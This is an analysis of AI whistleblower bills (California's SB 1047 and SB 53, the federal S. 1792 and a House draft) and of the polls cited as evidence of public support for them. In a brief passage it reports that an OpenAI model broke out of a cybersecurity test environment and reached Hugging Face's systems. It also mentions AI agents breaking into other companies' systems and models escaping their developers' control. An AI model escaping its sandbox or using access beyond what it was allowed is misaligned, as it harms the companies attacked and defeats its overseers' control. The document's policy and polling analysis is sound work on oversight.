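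In the August poll, 65% of voters supported SB 1047 as a whole and 25% opposed it. Neither this result nor any other poll on the bill is further evidence of public support for whistleblower protections.

AIPI had polled 1,000 California voters on 9 July, with a margin of error of 5.2 points, and found 59% in favour of the bill and 20% against. It also asked about eight elements of the bill, but not about whistleblower protection. The eight were safety measures, a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, cybersecurity and testing rules, checks on cloud computing customers, liability for catastrophes, tests for catastrophic capabilities, a public computing platform and emergency shutdown. Support ranged from 53% for the new office to 74% for safety measures, so support for the whole bill is a poor guide to support for any one part.

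Four of these elements appeared again in August, and support for each was 9 or 10 points higher than in July. Sampling error usually produces smaller differences. Opinion may have changed in under four weeks, but a change in wording, answer options or question order is at least as plausible an explanation.

In September, YouGov surveyed 1,136 registered voters across the country for Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047. The question, printed in the group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), described safety tests, safeguards against catastrophic harm and enforcement by the Attorney General, but did not mention whistleblowers. 78% supported the bill as described and 12% opposed it. The group's press release led with the 80% who thought Newsom should sign the bill, which came from another question that offered only "sign it" and "reject it".

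Other descriptions of SB 1047 drew less favourable responses. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reported that likely voters in California were very concerned that laws like it might hamper innovation and hurt jobs, and that they preferred federal to state policy by two to one. All these respondents were judging the bill by what the pollster chose to tell them.

Even a person who knows the whole bill can support it but dislike the whistleblower clause, which was roughly Anthropic's position by late August. Someone else might oppose the bill over its liability rules but still think a company should not punish an employee for warning the Attorney General.

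### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that he had highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered. That objection applied less to the whistleblower clause than to the rest of the bill, because the clause protected reports about any AI model, including smaller ones, by employees of covered-model developers and their contractors. The veto blocked the clause along with the rest of the bill.

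According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the clause took "notable steps" towards meeting the concerns of those who signed the June letter. Without the clause, AI employees in California still had Section 1102.5, which protects reports of lawbreaking. Legislators returned to the subject in 2025 with SB 53. The bill protected reports of catastrophic danger, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that it left out contractors. AIPI had not offered voters that combination.

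## 2025 and 2026: new bills and laws, and the polls cited for them

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025, and California enacted its own protections in SB 53 that September. In June 2026 two House members drafted a narrower bill, while Grassley tried to attach his proposal to the annual defence bill. The measures differ on points that pollsters ask about, such as which dangers are covered and who may receive a report. The National Whistleblower Center, which helped to draft Grassley's bill, cites a 2020 poll as evidence of public support for it, but that poll did not mention AI.

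### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The bill's supporters, like the "right to warn" signatories, base their case on the fact that AI companies know much more than outsiders. Senator Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, made this argument in a statement from his office (2025). In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's office quotes their observation that technology workers' past disclosures were often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

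The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports of such conduct because its definition of an "AI violation" covers any breach of federal law connected with AI and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would also protect reports of security lapses that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. In each case, a worker would be protected even if she was wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable.

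The engineer whose company released a model that helps people make biological weapons could therefore rely on a federal law. LawAI ranks this first among the bill's merits. Oddly, the wording refers to a company's failure to respond to a danger, not to the danger itself. Read strictly, it might not cover an engineer who warns her manager on the day she gets the test results, before the company has had time to respond. A court would probably avoid that reading because it would leave the most responsible employees unprotected, but the drafters could easily clarify the wording.

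Whether a danger is "substantial and specific" is also a matter of judgment. The whistleblower law for federal employees uses the same phrase, and courts applying it consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe.

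Under the bill, a worker could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company with authority to act, but not to a newspaper. The bill covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. AIWI supports it but would like it to protect more people.

#### Secrecy agreements and trade secrets

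Grassley's office complains that restrictive severance agreements and NDAs discourage AI workers from going to the government. The bill does not mention NDAs by name, but it provides that no contract or condition of employment can waive the rights it creates, including the right to go to court without arbitration first. If a company fired the engineer for writing to a regulator, her NDA probably would not be a defense. But the bill would not stop the company from asking recruits to sign an NDA that appears to forbid all disclosures, and some of them would believe it.

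The bill would also have done little for Daniel Kokotajlo. It forbids retaliation after employment ends, so a company could not cancel a former employee's equity because she told Congress about a danger. But Kokotajlo's equity was at risk because he refused to sign an agreement, not because he had made a report.

The bill's text does not settle whether it protects the engineer if she discloses trade secrets to report a danger that breaks no law. It protects a "lawful act" of providing information but does not amend trade secret law, so the federal immunity still would not apply if she attached confidential training methods to her report. Her employer could argue that the disclosure was not lawful, so the bill did not protect it. She could reply that Congress can't have meant to protect reports of danger but not the evidence for them.

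#### Remedies

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue the employer in federal court and have a jury hear the case. That would spare workers a wait like John Barnett's at OSHA.

If she won, she would get her job back with her seniority intact and receive double her lost pay with interest, plus compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill does not provide a reward like those the SEC pays.

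### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking the Act's safety and transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk.

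The definition of catastrophic risk makes this much narrower than the Senate bill. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

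The engineer with the bioweapon results probably meets this test. Other cases are harder. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. Under S. 1792, she would have to show that she reasonably believed the company was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger. Under SB 53, she would also need reason to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, unless the company had broken one of the Act's rules.

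SB 53 also protects only "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The engineer qualifies because she tests models for dangerous abilities. A colleague in sales who read her results might not, and outside contractors do not. Employees who fall outside the definition can still use Section 1102.5 to report a violation of the Act, but not to report a danger that breaks no rule.

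SB 53, however, is stronger than the Senate bill on contracts. LawAI had found a gap in an earlier draft, and legislators closed it by adding the word "contract" to the final text. A frontier developer may not even enter into an agreement that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice or by writing to them every year.

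Covered employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The company need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

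An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can temporarily halt the retaliation and must consider whether it is frightening other employees into silence. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the Senate bill's double back pay.

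In the European Union, the AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

### The House draft and the defence bill

CDO Magazine (2025) reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, planned to introduce a House version of Grassley's bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu. A year later, Obernolte and another Democrat, Lori Trahan, put a different whistleblower section into a much larger discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They kept the Senate bill's remedies, list of people who may receive reports, coverage of contractors and rule against waivers. But they redefined an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law, removing failure to respond to a danger from the definition, and dropped the separate protection for reporting security lapses.

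The draft may still protect reports of danger through another provision. It also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the statute on federal employees, one of which covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer's lawyer would argue that Congress meant to give AI workers the same protection. The company's lawyer would answer that those paragraphs concern disclosures by government employees and job applicants, so a private engineer cannot make a disclosure "under" them. Both readings are plausible, so an engineer deciding whether to risk her job could not be sure the draft would protect her.

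Limiting protection to reports of violations would matter less under this draft than under current law, because the draft would place new federal duties on companies. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors and give them access to unredacted records. An engineer who knew her company had refused the auditors' request for records could report a violation of federal law. If the company had shown the auditors everything and released the model anyway, she might again have no violation to report.

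The draft could also weaken SB 53. It would bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws of general application, so California could still enforce Section 1102.5. SB 53's whistleblower chapter applies only to frontier developers, so a company could argue that the ban covers the chapter. An employee could reply that the chapter regulates how companies treat their staff, not how they build models. If the company won, Californians would lose clear protection for reporting catastrophic dangers and gain a federal clause that may not cover dangers that break no law. The ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

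Grassley and Coons have meanwhile tried a quicker route for the Senate bill. On 24 June 2026 they submitted amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the defence authorisation bill for the coming fiscal year (Congressional Record, 2026). Congress passes such a bill every year, so lawmakers often try to attach other proposals to it. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections "nearly identical" to those in S. 1792. They say it adds contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

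| | S. 1792 | SB 53 | House draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers that break no law | Yes, if "substantial and specific" | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Unclear |
| Contractors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reports to government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure to the press or public | No | No | No |
| Agreements that forbid reports | Cannot waive the bill's rights | Developers may not make or enforce them | Cannot waive the draft's rights |
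| Back pay | Double | Not specified | Double |

None of these measures would protect the public leaks that AIPI asked about in June 2024. S. 1792 comes closest to the broad option in AIPI's August 2024 poll, because it includes contractors and doesn't require a violation. But the poll option's "any concerns about safety" is much broader than the bill's substantial and specific dangers.

### Where the measures stand in December 2026

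SB 53 is in force, but the Attorney General's first annual summary of employees' reports is not due until 2027, so it is unknown how often employees have used the law.

S. 1792 appears not to have moved since its introduction. BillTrack50 lists three Republican and four Democratic sponsors, and the last action it records is the bill's referral to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions on 15 May 2025. The National Whistleblower Center described the bill as "stalled in committee" in an article written before the November 2026 elections. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

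There is no clear evidence that the Senate has adopted the amendment. The Armed Services Committee had approved the defence bill earlier in June (Siegel, 2026, *Senate releases NDAA with permitting amendment*), so Grassley and Coons needed the full Senate or the final negotiators to add their text. Theirs was one of more than 200 amendments that senators submitted that day. The Congressional Record notes that it was "ordered to lie on the table", which here means that senators could call it up later, not that they had rejected it. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still considered it the proposal's best chance of a vote.

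Obernolte and Trahan's text was still a discussion draft in June, not yet formally introduced. By August, attention in the House had also turned to a FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems. It is uncertain whether the bill contains any whistleblower protection.

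### The Marist poll of 2020

Stephen Kohn, who founded the National Whistleblower Center, represented the anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers before the SEC. For evidence of public opinion, the center relies on a poll that Marist conducted for Whistleblower Network News, a news site that now carries an appeal for AI whistleblower protections.

Smulison, in *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, reports that 81% of likely voters said Congress should make it a priority to pass stronger laws protecting employees who report corporate fraud. In addition, 86%, apparently also of likely voters, supported stronger legal protections for federal whistleblowers. Since the second result is about government employees, only the 81% figure concerns workers at private companies, such as AI engineers.

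Smulison does not give the poll's date, and readers of an article about AI legislation could easily assume it was recent. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Marist Survey Results* (2020), Marist conducted the interviews from 11 to 16 September 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents can't have been thinking of OpenAI's exit agreements or the "right to warn" letter.

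The poll's method was sound. Interviewers called randomly selected mobile and landline numbers and surveyed 1,152 adults in English or Spanish. The margin of error was 3.5 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.5, well below that of AIPI's California poll. The 81% comes from a smaller group of 723 likely voters, whom Marist identified by their interest in the 2020 election, their voting history and their stated chance of voting. The margin for this group was 4.3 points, far too small for sampling error to account for the majority.

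The poll is therefore good evidence that, years before AI safety became a political issue, most voters liked the idea of protecting people who report corporate fraud. That makes the majorities AIPI later found easier to believe. If Americans already sympathised with corporate whistleblowers, AIPI could have found sympathy for those at AI companies without asking slanted questions.

The poll is much weaker evidence of public support for S. 1792. Fraud is illegal, and in 2020 federal law already protected many employees who reported it. The most important new protection in S. 1792 covers people who report dangers that break no law, and a voter could approve of exposing fraud but doubt that an engineer should report a lawful business decision to a regulator. The reported results also don't show how voters would weigh a report against an NDA or a trade secret.

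The word "priority" also inflates the 81% figure, because respondents asked about one worthy cause at a time can call it a priority without giving up anything else. In the same poll, 44% of likely voters said they would be more inclined to support a congressional candidate who backed stronger whistleblower protections. That share is large but little more than half of the 81%, which gives some indication of how much the issue mattered to respondents.

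The centre has since begun its own survey of members of Congress, asking where they stand on the bill. The answers may help campaigners decide whom to lobby, but they will not measure public opinion.

### Two AI polls from 2025 that did not ask

Demand Progress, a campaign group, was among the 22 organisations that endorsed S. 1792 in June 2025. It published two national polls on AI later that year, and neither included a question about whistleblowers.

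Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) polled 2,000 adults from 6 to 11 September. Its four AI questions covered dangerous uses, proof of safety before release, the choice between speed and oversight, and companies' liability for harm, and none of them mentioned employees.

Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports an online poll of 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November. Most of its 17 questions were about whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. Three concerned a plan to put that ban into the defence authorisation bill, the same kind of bill that Grassley and Coons later tried to amend. The answers to those three questions are not evidence of whether voters would support attaching whistleblower protection to such a bill.

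The bill's supporters had not asked voters about it in these polls, so the best evidence of public opinion on AI whistleblowers at the end of 2025 was still AIPI's polling from the summer of 2024. AIPI asked about the federal bill itself in June 2026.

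## June 2026: voters weigh a federal bill against the leaking of company secrets

On 10 and 11 June 2026, AIPI polled 1,007 likely voters online about the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792. Respondents read a description of the bill and then arguments from both sides, including the objection that employees might leak company secrets. Of the respondents, 69% supported the bill, 14% opposed it and 17% were not sure, with a reported margin of error of 4.2 points.

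AIPI ran this poll to test opinion on a range of AI proposals, not in response to a whistleblower scandal. Its report on the results, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), mentions as background the dispute over whether government safety reviews should be compulsory. It also mentions Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, to a vetted group of partners.

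### The wording of question 30

AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full text of the whistleblower question, which was number 30 of 35. The question begins by stating that Congress "is considering" a "bipartisan" bill from Senators Grassley and Coons, and it gives each man's party and state. "Is considering" overstated Congress's activity, since the bill had sat in a Senate committee for almost 13 months. "Bipartisan" probably mattered more, because even respondents who knew nothing about whistleblower law learned that a Republican and a Democrat both wanted the bill.

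AIPI then said the bill would bar an AI company from punishing an employee for telling the government about lawbreaking or "potential safety risks", whether to national security or to the public's health and safety. That is roughly right, but a "potential safety risk" is much easier to claim than the "substantial and specific danger" in the bill. An employee who reported a vague worry about next year's model could be protected under AIPI's wording but not under the bill's. AIPI also didn't mention that the bill protects reports to managers and provides remedies such as double back pay.

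Respondents next read that the bill would override "restrictive non-disclosure agreements that currently prevent many AI employees from speaking out". The bill would do this only indirectly, through its rule against contracts that waive an employee's rights. The claim that NDAs silence many employees is an argument for the bill, but AIPI put it in the description, where respondents would take it as fact. "Speaking out" also suggests a public statement, so some respondents may have thought the bill would free employees to talk to journalists, which it would not.

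The description combined the ban on retaliation with the override of NDAs, so respondents had to accept or reject both. A voter who wanted to protect the engineer's job but also hold her to her NDA could not express that view.

After the description, voters were given arguments for and against the bill. The argument for it was that a company's employees are often the only people with first-hand knowledge of safety problems, and that the law does too little to stop the company from punishing them. The argument against it was that companies could face expensive lawsuits and employees could "leak proprietary information under the guise of safety concerns".

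The bill wins by 69% to 31% even if every unsure respondent is counted as an opponent. At the bottom of the margin of error, support would be about 65%, and supporters would still outnumber everyone else by nearly two to one. This makes the result firmer than that of June 2024, when AIPI did not report how the other 31% divided between opponents and the undecided.

AIPI's report shortens the question to "Whistleblower protections" in a chart. A reader who saw only the chart would not know that respondents had been told about NDAs and had heard objections.

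### What the result says about trade secrets

Sixty-nine percent of voters supported the bill after reading that employees might abuse it to leak proprietary information. AIPI's releases from 2024, by contrast, do not show whether respondents heard about this risk. Supporters could have had very different reasons. Some may have doubted that employees would abuse the bill, while others may have expected some leaks but thought the bill was worth having despite them. Others may have reasoned that a report to the government isn't a leak, or may have skimmed the sentence about the risk.

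The 14% are no easier to interpret. An opponent might have worried about secrets, about legal costs, or about something AIPI did not mention.

The poll also does not show how much the leak objection reduced support for the bill. Respondents read it alongside a second objection and an argument for the bill, and AIPI did not ask a version without it. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) records 1,006 answers to this question, so practically the whole sample saw the same text. To measure the effect, AIPI could have removed the leak objection for a randomly chosen half of the respondents and compared the two halves. Even then, with about 500 people in each half and similar weighting, the results would have had to differ by about 8 points for sampling error to be an unlikely explanation.

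AIPI asked the same voters about seven other proposals, again giving an argument from each side. Support ranged from 55% to 71% and opposition from 13% to 26%, so the whistleblower bill was among the more popular proposals. Opposition was highest, at 26%, to working with other countries on shared safety standards, where opponents warned that foreign governments could gain influence over American companies. It was 23% for government testing of AI models, where critics warned of too much government influence over private firms. If voters had found leaks equally alarming, more than 14% might have opposed the whistleblower bill. This is only weak evidence, because the proposals differed as well as the objections.

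AIPI's wording may also have made the objection easier to dismiss. "Proprietary information" is a dry phrase that could mean a customer list or the weights of an expensive model. "Under the guise of safety concerns" describes an employee who is lying about her motives. AIPI did not ask about the harder case of an honest engineer whose evidence of danger contains a trade secret.

### Keeping secrets from foreign governments

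The same voters also wanted AI companies to guard their technology. In question 22, AIPI asked about requiring developers of powerful models to have strong cybersecurity, so that foreign governments could not obtain "proprietary AI technology". It found 70% in favour, 14% opposed and 17% unsure, almost the same as for the whistleblower bill. In another question, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and 17% to developers' freedom to innovate.

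AIPI has not published how many respondents supported both proposals (questions 22 and 30). Since 69% supported one and 70% supported the other, the overlap must be at least 39% of the sample, and it is probably much larger.

These voters' views were consistent, since a person can want to keep a company's methods from a foreign intelligence service and still want an engineer to be able to tell an American regulator that a model is dangerous. Whistleblowing may also help with security, because S. 1792 would protect employees who report lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

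The two results from the June 2024 poll are harder to reconcile. 80% wanted AI labs to guard their models against theft and 69% wanted to protect employees who publicly leak evidence that a company is compromising safety, so at least 49% must have supported both. Yet a foreign government can read anything an employee leaks to a newspaper. These answers are consistent if voters were thinking of different material for each question. A thief would learn very little about how to build the model from an internal memo about a skipped safety test, but might learn a lot from a detailed technical report. Neither poll asked voters to choose between security and disclosure when the same document contained both the evidence and the secret.

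The lower figure for security in 2026 is not good evidence that voters had become less worried about theft. Respondents heard a criticism of the proposal in 2026, but AIPI's 2024 release does not indicate whether respondents heard one then.

### The employers' case

AIPI says it measured policy preferences mainly by pairing each option with its strongest objection. But employers could make a much stronger case against the whistleblower bill than the single sentence that respondents read.

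They could start by pointing out that a court can give a wrongfully dismissed engineer her job back and make the company pay her lost wages, but it can't make rivals forget training methods that have become generally known. The law also stops treating those methods as a trade secret. A few pages about which experiments worked could save a competitor months. An honest employee who attaches too much to her report can do as much damage as one acting in bad faith.

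Employers might add that "the government" is large and prone to leaks. S. 1792 would let an employee go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress, and each new copy of a document could be stolen or lost. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a company could not sue a senator who read its secrets into the record.

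Employees may also take company files with them. The law firm Pepper Hamilton (2019) described this problem in a scenario written for employers. An employee's attorney contacts the company and confirms that his client has taken documents and files containing its trade secrets. The employee refuses to return them, claiming that a federal whistleblower provision makes him immune. A company in this position may not know exactly which files he has, whether they relate to the alleged wrongdoing, or who will see them next.

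The other objection in AIPI's question, about legal costs, also needs more explanation than one clause. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a safety report first, so that any later firing looks like retaliation. The company might have to defend the firing before a jury, and would have to pay its lawyers even if it won.

The motive for a dismissal can be very hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues describe the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she thought risky. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues see the case as an example of how rarely employees can prove retaliation. An employer could conclude instead that a company with a legitimate reason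 for a dismissal may also have trouble proving it.

### The reply, and the immunity Congress already grants

S. 1792 would not protect the disclosures that companies have most reason to fear. An engineer who sent training methods to a competitor, or posted them online, could still be fired and sued. Federal employees who receive a report commit a crime if they disclose any trade secrets in it without legal authority (18 U.S.C. § 1905).

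Supporters can also point out that Congress has already decided that some reports matter more than secrecy. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let companies sue for trade-secret theft in federal court. Congress included the immunity for whistleblowers because it did not want companies' new protection to deter informants from tipping off law enforcement, as the law firm Foley explains in *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers*.

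The text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, protects an employee from criminal and civil liability for confidential disclosures about a suspected violation of law. She may make them to an attorney or, directly or indirectly, to an official.

A federal judge in Pennsylvania applied the immunity in March 2018, dismissing trade-secret claims in *Christian v. Lannett* because the disclosures had been made confidentially to attorneys investigating a suspected violation. This was apparently the first such dismissal, according to *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018). Wallerstein and Stabile note in *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* that the immunity can also defeat claims under state trade-secret law. Otherwise, a company could avoid the immunity by bringing the same complaint under state law.

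For an AI employee, however, the immunity has serious gaps:

- It requires a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover the engineer with the bioweapon results.
- Her purpose must be "solely" to report or investigate the violation. If she was also in a pay dispute with the company, its lawyers could argue that she had another motive.
- The text protects the "disclosure" of a secret and does not mention taking or keeping files. That is the weak point in the position of Pepper Hamilton's imaginary employee.
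- It protects her only from liability under trade-secret law. On its face, it does not stop the company from firing her or suing her for breach of an NDA.

S. 1792 would help with the last of these gaps but would not amend the immunity. Congress could close the first gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers. It could also address some of the employers' concerns by limiting the immunity to material the employee reasonably needs to explain the danger.

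The leak objection is therefore much weaker against S. 1792 than it would be against a law that protected disclosure to the press. Since 2016, a rule has let employees take company secrets to the government when they suspect a crime or other violation. Employers have a stronger case when they object to the wholesale copying of files, or ask what an employee may attach to a report about conduct that is legal.

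AIPI didn't tell respondents about the existing immunity or its gaps. Knowing that employees could already report suspected crimes in this way might have reassured some respondents about leaks and persuaded others that the bill was less necessary. The 69% figure also doesn't show whether voters would extend the immunity to reports of dangers that aren't illegal.

### Telling the government and telling the public

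AIPI found 69% support in June 2024 as well, but for protecting a different act.

| | June 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | The public | The government |
| What the employee discloses | Information suggesting that the company is compromising safety | Potential safety risks or legal violations |
| NDAs | Not mentioned in AIPI's release | The bill would override them |
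| Objections | None mentioned in AIPI's release | Legal costs and leaks |
| Support | 69% | 69% |
| Opposition | Not reported | 14% |
| Unsure | Not reported | 17% |

Too much changed between the two polls for their results to show whether voters care whom an employee tells. A confidential report to a regulator is easier to defend than a public leak, which should have raised support in 2026, but the objections may have lowered it by a similar amount. Two years of news about AI could also have moved opinion in either direction. Even if nothing else had changed, sampling error alone could hide a real difference of about 6 points between the two results.

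The role of leaking also changed between 2024, when AIPI asked whether the law should protect an employee who leaks, and 2026, when leaking was the abuse that opponents warned about. Someone who approved of leaks about safety in 2024 might not have been much troubled by the opponents' warning in 2026.

The 2026 result is the better guide to opinion on S. 1792, since both the question and the bill concern reports to the government. Campaigners for protecting employees who go to the press can cite only the 2024 result, which is weaker evidence because the exact wording and the level of opposition are missing. The 2026 result doesn't support their case, since a voter may favor a confidential report to a regulator precisely because it keeps the information out of the newspapers.

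### Polls since June 2026

No pollster appears to have published another question about AI whistleblowers between July and early December 2026, despite a series of AI security incidents and many polls on AI.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the clearest example of AI polling that doesn't ask about whistleblowers. It lists the AI questions in a national survey of 1,320 adults conducted from 16 June to 19 July, which cover people's use of AI, its expected effects, regulation and data centres.

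Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, after July's Hugging Face hack and other breaches had made AI safety a prominent political issue. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 74% of respondents distrusted the leaders of AI companies, but it reports no question about whistleblowers. People who distrust executives may be more willing to protect employees who contradict them, but the 74% figure doesn't measure support for legal protections.

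Inquire, a firm run by a Republican pollster, tested ten AI safety proposals on about 500 likely voters in each of Iowa and Ohio from 19 to 22 October. All ten had at least 73% support in both states. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six of them, including government testing before release and stronger parental controls. Whistleblower protection is not one of the six, but it could be among the other four. Two more polls made news for their findings on the pace of AI. In one, half of voters thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). In the other, Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it (CBS News, 2026, *Will AI harm humans?*).

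In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation released seven questions from a survey of Iowans and withheld 52 others for later. The seven cover subjects such as deepfakes, audits and a new federal AI agency, but not whistleblowers. The other 52 may include a question about whistleblowers, but the fieldwork ended on 23 June, so the answers would not show how people reacted to the incidents that followed.

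Those incidents could have changed opinion in either direction. A voter alarmed by AI agents that break into other companies' systems might be more eager for employees to warn the government early. The same voter might also want AI companies to keep everything they know about building such agents secret, and be less forgiving of an employee who discloses any of it outside the company.

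## How support divides by party and whether it has changed

In June 2026, 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported protection for AI whistleblowers. Two years earlier, support was 75% among Democrats and 68% among Republicans. Sampling error could account for the gap in each year and for the apparent change in the gap, but it is much less likely to account for the majority support within each party.

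| | June 2024, US voters | August 2024, California voters | June 2026, US likely voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | Not reported | 68% |
| Republicans | 68% | Not reported | 70% |
| Independents | Not reported | Not reported | 69% |
| All | 69% | 69% | 69% |

AIPI's June 2024 release doesn't report support among independents, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. If Democrats and Republicans made up the same shares of that sample as they did in 2026 (35% and 34%), support among everyone else would have been about 63%, given the overall figure of 69%.

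AIPI's California release for August 2024 gives party figures only for SB 1047 as a whole, which 72% of Democrats, 62% of independents and 57% of Republicans supported. The whistleblower clause was a small part of that bill, so the 15-point gap between Democrats and Republicans isn't a measure of how they divide on whistleblower protections.

### How large a gap the polls could detect

The margin of error on a gap between two groups is larger than the margin for either group, because both figures are uncertain. AIPI's 2026 crosstabs count 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. If these were simple random samples, the margin on the gap between them would be:

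1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 362 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 339) ≈ 7 points

Weighting widens the 7-point margin of error on the gap between the parties. A random sample of 1,007 people would have an overall margin of 3.1 points, but AIPI reported 4.2, which implies a design effect of about (4.2 / 3.1)², or roughly 1.8. If weighting affected both parties as much as the whole sample, the margin on the gap is about 9 points (7 × √1.8). The measured Republican lead is 2 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from a Democratic lead of 7 to a Republican lead of 11.

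In 2024, support was 7 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, but the margin of error on that gap was probably about 11 points. Support could have been anywhere from 18 points higher among Democrats to 4 points higher among Republicans. This estimate also assumes that the party proportions matched those of 2026, because AIPI did not say how many Democrats and Republicans it interviewed. That would mean about 530 Democrats and 500 Republicans among the 1,481 voters. With a random sample, the margin on the gap would be about 5.5 points, but the published margin of 5.0 points for the full sample implies a design effect of nearly 4, which doubles the margin on the gap.

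That poll was still precise enough to detect large partisan differences. In the same release, Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to support rules against AI misinformation and 20 points more likely to want broadcasters to disclose AI-made political ads. The parties differed much less on whistleblower protection.

In its 2026 report, AIPI calls partisan differences "negligible". That fits the 2-point gap in its sample, but the gap among all likely voters could still be 8 or 10 points. To reduce the margin of error on the gap to 5 points, AIPI would have needed about 1,200 people from each party, or about 3,500 in all.

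However, Democrats and Republicans are very unlikely to be as divided on the whistleblower bill as they are on ordinary partisan questions. In the same poll, 81% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats approved of Donald Trump's performance as president. Support for the bill is above 60% in both parties, even at the low end of each party's margin of error. Opposition was also similar, at 16% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans. Independents were less often opposed (10%) and more often unsure (21%).

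### Did the parties change places?

Support among Democrats went from 7 points above support among Republicans to 2 points below it, a swing of 9 points. The margin of error on that swing, which combines the margins on the two gaps, is about 14 points (√(11² + 9²)), so the polls are consistent with no swing. Even if the two parties had held identical views in both years, the lead would have switched parties between the polls about half the time by chance.

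The change within each party is also too small to distinguish from noise. Democratic support fell by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and Republican support rose by 2 points, with a slightly larger margin of error.

Some reversal is plausible because Joe Biden was president in June 2024 and Donald Trump was president in June 2026, and the 2026 question was about reports to the government. Some Democrats may have been reluctant to send company information to the Trump administration, while some Republicans may have trusted it more. Support for government testing of AI models for national security risks fits this explanation: 65% of Republicans supported it, compared with 56% of Democrats.

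Other answers from the same voters fit poorly with the idea that distrust of the administration drove Democrats' answers. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to prefer compulsory government review of advanced models to voluntary review (70% to 62%), and to want government rather than companies to lead on safety standards (67% to 61%). Distrust should have affected those answers too. The 2024 question was about leaks to the public, so even a real change in the gap could be due to the different audience rather than a change in anyone's views.

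### Three results of 69%

AIPI asked about public leaks in the first poll, the breadth of protection in the second and a bill on reports to the government in the third, so the three identical results don't prove that opinion held steady for two years.

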